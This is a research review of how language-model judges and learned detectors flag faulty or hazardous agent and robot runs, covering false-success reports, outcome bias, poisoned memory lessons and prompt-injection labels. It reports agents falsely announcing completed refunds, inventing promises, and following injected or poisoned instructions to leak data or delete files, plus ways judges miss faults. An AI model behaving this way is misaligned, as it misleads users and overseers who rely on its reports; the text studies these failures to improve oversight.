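The step-checking judge flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. With so few clean runs, its actual rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3.6 percent. At that rate, if 5 percent of a company's runs were faulty, about 41 percent of the judge's alarms would be false.

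A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, got the same step-checking instructions and flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its Δ was about zero. Its recall of 99 percent was the highest in the study, so a developer who compared judges by recall alone would have chosen it.

### What the judge sees and what the question asks

The two main judges saw different information and had different tasks, so Mohammadi tested all four combinations of information and task to separate their effects. The results below are for the faults that left the reply unchanged.

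| | Question about the reply | Instruction to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the request and reply | Δ = 0 | Δ ≈ 0 |
| Sees every step | Δ = 0.69 | Δ = 1.00 |

The top row shows the effect of missing evidence alone, and its result applies to any model, however capable, that bases its verdict only on the request and the reply.

The bottom row shows the effect of the question alone. The judge that saw every step, but had been told to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to, still flagged all 100 runs with an unchecked or excessive refund. It flagged 32 of the 50 runs with an invented product and only 6 of the 50 in which the agent never read the policy. The narrow question thus reduced detection mainly for the less conspicuous faults, which didn't involve money. This suggests that, in the cup episode, a model asked only about delivery might still mention a hard blow but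 couldn't be relied on to mention that the arm passed too close to someone.

Neither change solved the problem of invented promises. For example, one reply ended by telling the customer that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, although nothing in the run mentioned one. The step-checking judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92, even though its instructions included a rule that the reply must assert only what the agent had observed. The judge caught all eight promises of an apology voucher but only one of the 42 runs with one of the other three invented sentences. In 11 of its 41 misses, it mentioned the invented sentence in its written reasoning and accepted it. Taking the majority of three verdicts didn't help, because all three verdicts were passes in 32 of the 42 runs that the majority missed.

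A judge can see the evidence, be asked the right question, and still miss the fault, without any sign that the result swayed it. Newer models have this problem too. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026) tested judges that saw every step and rated its safety. The judge GLM-5.2 caught 88 percent of the unsafe runs in one collection but only 31 percent in another, which tests whether agents carry sensitive data from one service to another.

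### Agents that wrongly report success

In the support-desk runs, most replies were accurate about the result. But real agents sometimes say they have finished a task when they haven't, and a judge may believe them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this kind of failure false success. It differs from an unsafe success, in which the agent does complete the task.

Advani examined 9,876 runs by eight models on tau2-bench, the successor to the airline and shop tasks described earlier. The models failed 1,730 of them. Advani used text patterns to sort these failures by the agent's closing message, and 616 (36 percent) were false successes, such as an agent announcing a refund that wasn't in the database. In another 753, the agent admitted that it couldn't finish or handed the case over, and the rest were ambiguous. People who checked 200 of the labels agreed with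 91.5 percent of them.

The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with two Claude models at 30 to 35 percent and the Gemini models and GLM-5 at 40 to 50 percent. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it tended to use this reasoning to justify the claim that the action had worked instead of checking. The share was 45 percent in the airline tasks and 47 percent in the shop tasks, but only 3 percent in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customers could check the result themselves. Independent checking might discourage false claims, although tau2-bench has only one domain where customers can check.

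Five language models then judged a sample of 295 runs. The table gives their AUROC for telling false successes from real ones under four of Advani's conditions.

| Judge | Whole record | Closing message removed | All the agent's words removed | Task's requirements added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
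| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | not tested |

Telling the judges to review the run turn by turn, or to check five criteria, didn't help much either. No combination exceeded 0.65. All five judges are older models, so current ones may do better.

### Does a confident ending sway the judge?

Advani's explanation is that judges take a confident closing message as proof of completion. Among runs that had all failed, three of the judges gave completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, to runs that ended with a confident claim than to runs that ended with an admission of failure. But an admission of failure is good evidence of failure, so a sensible judge should also rate those runs as less complete. The gap is too large to ignore, but it could arise because judges were swayed by confidence or because they made fair use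 of the admission.

Removing the closing message is a better test, because the rest of the record stays the same. It raised the AUROC of four judges and lowered that of the fifth, for an average gain of about 0.03. If confident endings were the main problem, the judges should have improved much more. They seem to have struggled mostly to work out from the record whether the task was done, even when they had the task's full requirements.

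In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure as confident claims of completion, and about 20 to 25 percent of the verdicts changed. The wording of the ending can therefore change a verdict even when the agent's actions stay the same. But the rewriting also removed truthful admissions, so some judges may have changed their verdicts because they had lost useful evidence.

The paper's second benchmark, AppWorld, adds less evidence than it seems to. Its agents operate everyday apps and report success or failure through a database entry. The best judge reached an AUROC of only 0.54 at separating false successes from honestly reported failures. But the judges had to say whether the task was complete, and the correct answer was "no" for both groups, so a perfect judge could give every run the same score and get an AUROC of 0.5.

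A simple classifier trained on word frequencies did much better than the judges on tau2-bench, with an AUROC of 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks. If reviewers could check only the 10 percent of runs with the highest scores, they would find 72 percent of the false successes using the classifier and 13 percent using the best judge. But half of the classifier's alarms were false, and its AUROC fell to 0.67 when it was transferred between the airline and shop tasks. It also had labelled examples, while the judges had none. Although the labels depend on the wording of the closing message, relearning the labelling rule is unlikely to explain all of the classifier's performance, because a version trained without the closing messages did almost as well as one trained on them alone.

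### Changing the result and nothing else

To measure outcome bias in a model, an experimenter has to vary the result while keeping everything else fixed, as Baron and Hershey did. One comparison in *trajectory-judge* comes close. In 50 runs the agent skipped the eligibility check, refunding the right amount in 25 and too much in the other 25. The step-checking judge flagged all 50, so it showed no sign of leniency after a correct refund. But the fault was easy to spot, and the judge had been warned in its instructions that a run can be faulty even if its final answer is right. A bias could still appear with subtler faults or without the warning.

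*Lessons from Luck* (2026) has the right design for a related question, whether an agent that writes itself lessons after each run learns from chance. In 256 invented settings, a scripted earlier run had picked either the more or the less reliable of two tools, and the experimenters assigned its success or failure. The model then wrote a lesson, and a fresh session of the same model read it before choosing a tool. In exploratory findings, the assigned outcome influenced the next choice through some of the lessons. The study measured an agent's later decisions rather than a judge's safety labels.

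A judge can also be swayed by someone else's verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example in which a model judging an agent's transfer of 200 rows of data could inspect the database itself. The model confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and scored the run 0.99. When a false note from a supposed expert was added to its instructions, it confirmed the same 200 rows but scored the run 0.70 and failed it. The evidence and the question were the same both times, so the note must have lowered the score. The false note made the judge too strict, whereas a label of "task completed" would be more likely to make it too lenient.

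The same approach would work for hazard labels. An experimenter could give the video of the robot hitting the forearm two endings, one in which the cup reaches the tray and one in which it falls to the floor. Two groups of judges would each watch a different ending and rate the blow, and a third group would rate it from a version that stops just after the blow. A difference between the first two groups would be outcome bias, and comparing each with the third would show which way its ending had moved the ratings. The experimenter would have to make clear that the force of the blow was the same, because otherwise a judge could reasonably take the fallen cup as a sign of a harder blow.

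### Injected faults and real ones

Paired discrimination requires a matching run without the fault for every faulty run. Such pairs are easy to make by injecting faults but rarely available for real mistakes. Injected faults also differ from real mistakes in ways that affect the judges. Each of Mohammadi's faulty runs breaks the procedure at one step and otherwise follows it, while a real agent's first mistake often leads to others. The six faults are equally common by design, and four of them leave the reply unchanged.

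To compare real mistakes with injected ones, Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 requests itself. None of its replies matched the script's word for word. An automatic checker found faults in 13 runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13, although it had caught 44 of the 50 injected early stops in the same round of tests. In the 7 runs it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded as if the matter was settled. The injected early stops instead ended with a message that the agent was still looking into the request.

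The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed, compared with 4 of 47 for the step-checking judge. The difference between the share of faulty runs flagged and the share of passed runs flagged was 46 percentage points for the reply-only judge and 38 for the step-checking judge, so the step-checking judge no longer had a large advantage. Thirteen faulty runs are too few to show which judge is better on real mistakes. The same model acted as both agent and judge, and the checker can't detect invented promises or a needless second look at the order.

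A hazard detector needs labels for real episodes, so it is best to treat a judge's score on injected faults as an upper estimate until people have checked its verdicts on a sample of real episodes. That sample should include both successes and failures, and both episodes the judge passed and episodes it flagged. Otherwise, the reviewers would never see an unsafe success that the judge had missed.

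## Trials of labels that separate danger from task failure

Most attempts to improve on outcome labels mark the step at which a failed episode began to go wrong. This makes failure detectors more useful, but it doesn't make them hazard detectors, because successful episodes usually have no such step to mark. A few newer labels record danger itself, and some experiments restart or pair episodes so that danger varies while progress stays the same.

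### Marking when a failure began

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, compared four ways of adding timing. Their detector, VLA-TuG, is a small network that reads the internal activations of the model controlling the robot. They trained it on 3,180 simulated episodes and labeled each failed episode with a failure time. This is the earliest point at which the mistake that caused the failure becomes apparent or, if there was no single mistake, when a human operator would have taken over. A Gemini model found these times from video, first roughly, then more precisely on a slowed clip, for about one cent per failed episode.

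All four schemes count every step of a successful episode as normal, but they treat the steps of a failed episode differently. The last three columns give the detection score on LIBERO-X, a varied set of simulated tasks, for tasks the detector had not trained on.

| Scheme | Early steps | Last 2.4 seconds before the failure time | Later steps | New tasks | New combinations | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
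| Everything before the failure | failing | failing | left out | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| Just before the failure | normal | failing | left out | 39.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| Just before and after | normal | failing | failing | 31.3 | 25.0 | 17.0 |
| Whole episode | failing | failing | failing | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 |

The score is the percentage of failures caught at or before the failure time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. A detector that raised alarms at random at the start of episodes would score 20.

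The best scheme marks correct early steps as failing, which Park and colleagues criticise as label noise. Removing that noise in the second scheme made no difference on new tasks and lowered the score on new skills from 39.0 to 25.5. These results fit the earlier argument that a hindsight label on an early step is a fair sample of the chance of eventual failure. The test also counts an alarm at the very first step as early, so a detector could gain by recognising difficult tasks and forecasting failure before the robot has done anything wrong.

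The steps after the failure did more damage because, Podolinsky and colleagues argue, they teach a detector what a failed episode looks like instead of what leads to one. Those steps also account for much of the extra length that makes elapsed time predictive of failure. Leaving them out probably weakens that shortcut too, although the study has no elapsed-time baseline to test this.

The advantage is less clear on other data. On the ten long LIBERO tasks, with the π₀.₅ policy, whole-episode labels scored 52.0 on unseen tasks and the best LIBERO-X scheme scored 47.9, but scores varied widely between data splits. On a real robot arm, VLA-TuG scored 25.8 and a version of *SAFE*, which uses whole-episode labels, scored 25.1. Moving every failure time one second later put *SAFE* ahead.

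VLA-TuG also predicts which of ten types of failure is coming. One type covers knocking over, pushing away or dropping an object, and accounts for about 11 percent of the LIBERO-X failures. This type is close to a hazard label, but only failed episodes have a failure type. If a robot sweeps a salt shaker off the counter and then finishes its task, all its steps count as normal.

### Step labels on a small share of the data

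In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) asked people to label individual steps. A step counts as failing if the robot is no longer making meaningful progress, for example because it has missed the object or is stuck. Unlike the VLA-TuG schemes, this allows a successful episode to contain failing steps. If the robot misses a mug, recovers and completes the task, the steps between the miss and the recovery count as failing. But if the robot hits a person's forearm without slowing down, it is still making progress, so the steps during the collision count as normal.

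People had to inspect episodes frame by frame to make these labels, so the method tries to train with few of them. It first trains a detector on signals computed from the robot's planned movements, such as disagreement between successive plans and unusually small or large motions. It then picks the episodes on which this detector is least certain, and people label only those. The limit was 15 percent of the episodes from three training tasks, or at most about 23 episodes.

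With the π₀ policy, the resulting detector separated failing from normal steps on unseen tasks with an AUROC of 0.905, compared with 0.766 for the better version of *SAFE*. Choosing the episodes at random lowered the AUROC to 0.783, and skipping the first training stage lowered it to 0.618. The first stage alone scored 0.307, much worse than guessing, possibly because π₀ often fails by repeating the same grasp, which produces consistent plans. With the OpenVLA policy, the method had no advantage on unseen tasks (0.665, compared with 0.677 for *SAFE*).

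These scores may partly reflect elapsed time. Once a failed episode has gone wrong, every remaining step counts as failing, so failing steps tend to come late and a step counter might predict many of the labels. Ma and colleagues don't report how well a step counter would score. When Podolinsky and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description, their version scored 20 to 26 on unseen LIBERO-X tasks, close to the score for random alarms. This is weak evidence against the method because they used different labels and a different test, and didn't have the original code.

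### Finding the step without step labels

Hide-and-Seek, the detector from Park and colleagues, needs only episode labels. It is trained to score failed episodes higher than successful ones, and it marks the sharpest jump in a failed episode's score as the start of the failure.

The estimated starts are close to the annotated ones on average. In failed OpenVLA episodes, the jump came 41.7 percent of the way through and the annotated start 40.1 percent, compared with 47.0 and 47.8 percent for π₀. Averages can agree even when individual episodes don't, so the effect on accuracy is a more useful comparison. Replacing the estimated starts with annotated ones during training barely changed balanced accuracy on unseen tasks for OpenVLA (0.836 against 0.834) and raised it from 0.892 to 0.924 for π₀. The better version of *SAFE* reached 0.775 for OpenVLA and 0.801 for π₀ on the same tasks, so most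 of the benefit was available without any step labels.

In one failure the paper illustrates, a robot collides with a mug it has just put down and gets stuck. If the robot had freed itself and finished the task, training would have treated the collision as part of a success.

VLA-TuG, FailureSpot and Hide-and-Seek all still predict task failure. Better timing can let someone stop the robot before it drops the cup, but none of the three is trained on labels that would enable it to warn about the forearm.

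### Marking the first hazardous step

*DreamGuard* uses labels that don't depend on the task's result. It checks each action that a software agent proposes before the agent carries it out, and it learns from two labels. The first is 1 for an action that would cause a concrete hazard. The second gives advance warning over the three steps before the first hazardous one. If that step is k steps away, the label is

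exp(−(k − 1)/1.5),

which gives 0.26 three steps before the hazard, 0.51 two steps before and 1 one step before. Earlier steps get 0. This is a short-horizon label like the ten-step label in the theory section, so the ideal score doesn't fall merely because the agent has nearly finished.

The researchers trained the detector on SafetyDrift, a collection of runs in which ordinary-looking actions add up to a violation. For instance, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a workspace folder and later create a public link to it. The researchers then tested the same detector, with the same alarm thresholds, on three other benchmarks.

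| Benchmark | Unsafe runs with an alarm | Safe runs with an alarm | Agreement on the exact first hazardous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 96.3% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 88.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 84.9% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 79.6% |

The SafetyDrift percentages are all multiples of 1/27, so that test may have had only 27 runs of each kind. The drop on the other benchmarks suggests a developer would need to adjust the thresholds for each new setting.

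Both labels seem useful. On ASSE-Security, removing the predictor of immediate hazards lowered the share of unsafe runs that triggered an alarm from 77.2 to 37.5 percent. Removing the advance-warning predictor raised false alarms from 9.8 to 24.9 percent.

It is less clear what triggers the early alarms. On SafetyDrift, alarms that came before the hazard were 3.63 steps early on average, so at least some came at steps where both labels were zero. The detector might have picked up signs of the coming hazard, or it might have recognised a type of task that often ends badly. Progress could also still act as a shortcut, in the opposite direction from before. If hazards in the training runs usually come late, because risk builds up over many steps, the detector could learn to treat late steps as dangerous. The crossed test from the theory section would show whether it did.

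### Separate labels for danger and completion

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) label danger and task failure separately in *ExpGuard*. They study agents that save lessons from past runs and reuse them later. These lessons can be harmful. In their example, an agent relies on an unverified note that routine cleanup means clearing the whole workspace, and deletes project files when the user asked it to remove only temporary ones.

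To label a lesson, the method saves the state just before the agent would use it and runs the task twice from there. One run uses the original lesson and the other uses a version in which a language model has neutralised the instructions. Let A be 1 if an attack succeeds and U be 1 if the agent completes the legitimate task. The two labels are

- attack risk = 1 if A(original) > A(neutral), and otherwise 0
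- task-failure risk = 1 if U(neutral) > U(original), and otherwise 0.

Suppose a lesson tells the agent to send customer data to an outside address before finishing a report. The agent finishes the report with both the original lesson and the neutral version, but it leaks the data only with the original. The attack label is therefore 1 and the task-failure label is 0, so the method identifies an unsafe success that a task-success label would miss.

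When an evaluator can't tell whether the attack succeeded, Chen and colleagues leave out the attack label for that pair and keep the other label if it is valid. Treating the unknown result as "no attack" would teach the detector that hard-to-check runs are safe.

The labels measure how much a lesson contributes to harm, not how dangerous the run is. If the data leaks with both versions, the attack label is 0. That label is appropriate for deciding whether to reuse the lesson but would be wrong for a hazard detector monitoring the run. Each pair of labels requires two complete runs, or more if the agent's behaviour varies by chance.

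In use, the system acts on the larger of the two predicted risks. A lesson with a 70 percent risk of task failure and a 5 percent risk of attack therefore gets the same treatment as one with the figures reversed. This is reasonable if both lessons need repair, but a person who sees only the larger number can't tell whether the lesson is dangerous or just unhelpful.

### Learning survival from one bit

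A robot can also learn about danger separately from its goal while it is learning to act. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) starts from contrastive reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns to reach goals by comparing the places it reached after an action with unrelated places. If the robot falls, training uses only the places it reached before the fall, but gives them the same total weight as those from a long, safe run. An action that gets the robot to its goal and then into a wall can therefore look as good as one that gets it there safely.

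Their method, Safe-CRL, restores the missing information with a quantity called survival mass. If a robot lasts L more steps before a failure, the survival mass is

Z = 1 − γᴸ,

where γ is 0.99 in the experiments. It is 0.10 for a robot that lasts 10 steps and 0.63 for one that lasts 100. The true value of an action for reaching a goal is the average survival mass after that action, multiplied by how strongly the surviving futures favour the goal. Standard training estimates a distorted version of the second factor and omits the first.

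The survival label is a single bit. For each recorded step, the method draws a random number of steps, 100 on average, and checks whether the robot failed within that time. A small network learns to predict the label's average value, and the method adds the logarithm of that prediction to the score for reaching the goal. Because the label's definition doesn't include the goal, reaching the goal can't make an unsafe action look safe.

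Across 12 simulated navigation and walking tasks, Safe-CRL spent at least as much time at the goal as the original method, and clearly more in nine. It also survived longer. Episodes in these tasks continue after the agent reaches the goal, so a fall just after arrival still counts as a failure, which a recording that stopped at success would miss.

Only designated failures count, including falls in most of the walking tasks and entry into marked hazard areas. Bumping into a maze wall has no penalty. The method also records survival if no failure occurs before the recording ends, which can make steps near the 1,000-step time limit look safer than they are. With 50 steps left, about 60 percent of the random checks extend past the limit and can't detect a failure that happens after it. Chen and colleagues would exclude such unknown outcomes.

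### Exposure to an attack and its success

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a web page or document that an agent will read. A developer can label whether the attack succeeded, as in *ExpGuard*, or only whether the agent was exposed to the hidden instruction.

Exposure labels don't count a run as safe just because the agent was unable to carry out the attack. If an agent reads an instruction to forward a password and tries to follow it but calls the wrong email tool, the attack fails. An exposure label still marks that run as dangerous. It also marks runs in which the agent noticed the instruction and ignored it, so it can't show whether the agent behaved well.

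AUROC scores for exposure and for attack success aren't comparable. Suppose an agent reads a hidden instruction in 50 of 100 runs and the attack succeeds in 10 of them. A detector that flags exactly the 50 exposed runs has an AUROC of 1.0 for exposure. Its AUROC for success is only 0.78, because 40 of the flagged runs ended without a successful attack. A detector that scores 0.85 for success may therefore predict successful attacks better than one with a perfect score for exposure.

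### Restarting from the same state

Labels from different episodes always mix danger with other differences, such as the task, the elapsed time and the robot's progress. Restarting from a saved state holds these fixed. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored saved robot states and let the robot continue from them, 128,340 times in total, to measure recoverability, meaning whether the robot can still complete the task from a given state.

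Recoverability is a better target for a failure detector than a guess about when a mistake became visible. A robot that has dropped a cup within easy reach may recover nearly every time, while one that has pushed it behind a cupboard may never recover. But if restarts are judged only by task success, they again confuse success with safety, as they did for mathematical solutions.

Counting injuries in the continuations instead, as suggested earlier, takes more restarts. If a state leads to harm 2 percent of the time, a set of 20 restarts will show no harm about two thirds of the time. Estimating that 2 percent with a standard error of 1 percentage point takes about 200 restarts. At 200 restarts per state, 128,340 restarts would cover about 640 states.

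### Pairing safe and harmful episodes

Matched pairs in training data can also separate danger from task failure. *Agent Safety From Within* uses pairs of safe and harmful examples for software agents, much as Fan and colleagues paired safe and unsafe successes to train a robot. If both members of a pair are equally close to completion and end the same way, a detector cannot use progress or the result to identify the harmful one.

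The safe and dangerous versions of an episode also have to match in other ways. If a language model writes all the safe versions, a detector may learn to recognise the model's style. Changing one fact in each episode, such as whether the recipient of a file has permission to see it, leaves less room for accidental differences. Including pairs from early, middle and late in the task also helps, because a detector could still learn to link danger with a particular stage if danger appears only there.

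### What better labels cost

Step labels usually take more work than outcome labels, but how much more varies widely. The Gemini annotations for VLA-TuG cost less than $50 in total. FailureSpot used human labels for only a small share of its training episodes, but it also needed them for the test episodes to measure the result. A project that reduces its training labels may still need many careful labels for evaluation.

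People also disagree about when trouble began. In the *DreamGuard* audit of ASSE-Security, two annotators chose the same first hazardous step 79.6 percent of the time and came within one step of each other 89.6 percent of the time. Park and colleagues report higher agreement with their failure times, which GPT-5.2 chose and four researchers accepted in 90.7 percent of 304 ratings. But the researchers saw each chosen time marked on the video and could accept small errors, which is easier than finding the moment independently. All four accepted the model's choice in only 75 percent of the episodes.

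Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of when a failure begins. Suppose a robot misses a mug at step 50, tries twice more and wanders off at step 120. Under FailureSpot's definition, the failure begins at about step 50, when the robot first clearly departs from the task. Park and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for the first irreversible mistake or the point at which the robot clearly couldn't recover, which might be step 120. An alarm at step 80 would then be late by the first definition and early by the second.

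An error of one step matters little if the warning window is long, but it can matter a lot for a stop button. On LIBERO-X, delaying every failure time by up to two seconds did not change the detectors' ranking. A developer can run this check with any set of step labels, because it only requires rescoring the existing output.

Hazard labels also cover only the harms that someone thought to list. A robot with limits on force and tilt could still spill bleach near food, and an agent with a rule against leaking passwords could still send a cruel message to a customer. Outcome labels sometimes catch such harms when they also make the task fail, which is a good reason to keep them alongside hazard labels. Having people check a sample of episodes with no recorded violation could reveal other unlisted harms.

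### When someone acts on the alarm

Better prediction doesn't guarantee better results, because an intervention can spoil an episode that would have gone well. According to *RESCUE*, interventions do more harm than good when the false-alarm rate exceeds roughly 2 to 3 percent, even with an ideal detector.

A simple calculation shows how the limit can be so low. Let π be the share of episodes that would fail without intervention, d the share of these that the detector catches, and r the share of caught failures that the intervention rescues. Let f be the share of would-be successes with a false alarm, and c the share of those that the intervention ruins. The change in the success rate is then

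πdr − (1 − π)fc,

and it is positive only if f is below πdr / ((1 − π)c).

Suppose a robot fails in 5 percent of episodes, and the detector catches every failure. If stepping in rescues 30 percent of the failures but ruins 60 percent of the successes it interrupts, the detector lowers the overall success rate when more than 2.6 percent of successes trigger false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the overall success rate would fall by 4.2 percentage points. If the robot failed half the time, the break-even false-alarm rate would be 50 percent, so the same detector would raise the overall success rate.

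Park and colleagues report their main results at settings that allow false alarms in 15 to 25 percent of successful episodes. Podolinsky and colleagues can set a threshold that guarantees, with 90 percent confidence, both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught early, provided that new episodes resemble the old ones. With false alarms limited to 20 percent, they could guarantee catching only 35 percent of failures, and only in 7 of 14 training runs. In the other seven, the method produced no threshold, so the developer at least learns that the detector isn't good enough.

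From the same two rates, they calculate the smallest share of alarms that should be correct:

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α),

where α is the maximum false-alarm rate and β the minimum share of failures caught. About 58 percent of their LIBERO-X episodes failed, so the result is about 71 percent. For a robot that fails 5 percent of the time, the same guarantee gives only 8 percent.

These calculations count only task success. If the alarms also prevented one serious injury in every 100 episodes, most people would accept 4.2 fewer deliveries. A developer can't assess that trade-off without measuring harm separately, and a failure detector may not prevent the injury.

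Park and colleagues found some direct evidence that acting on a score can help. They had the π₀ policy propose several movements at each decision and carry out the one with the lowest failure score. The success rate rose from 83.4 to 87.4 percent. Because the robot never stops, a false alarm doesn't interrupt the task as it usually would. But the experiment measured only task success, so the same procedure could favour pushing past someone's arm if that made delivery more likely.

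*DreamGuard* reports a test that measures danger as well as task completion. A GPT-5.1 agent worked through 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases with simulated tools. Without a guard, it stayed safe in 9 of the unsafe cases and completed 49 of the harmless ones. With *DreamGuard*, it stayed safe in 35 and completed 47. With another guard, SafePred, it stayed safe in 20 but completed only 35.

This is better evidence for a hazard detector than an AUROC because it accounts for interruptions to harmless work. However, the best guard beat the next-best by only three unsafe cases, and the test measured usefulness only on the harmless cases. A guard that stopped all work as soon as it flagged a possible attack would get full credit for safety, even if the agent could have ignored the attack and finished the user's task.
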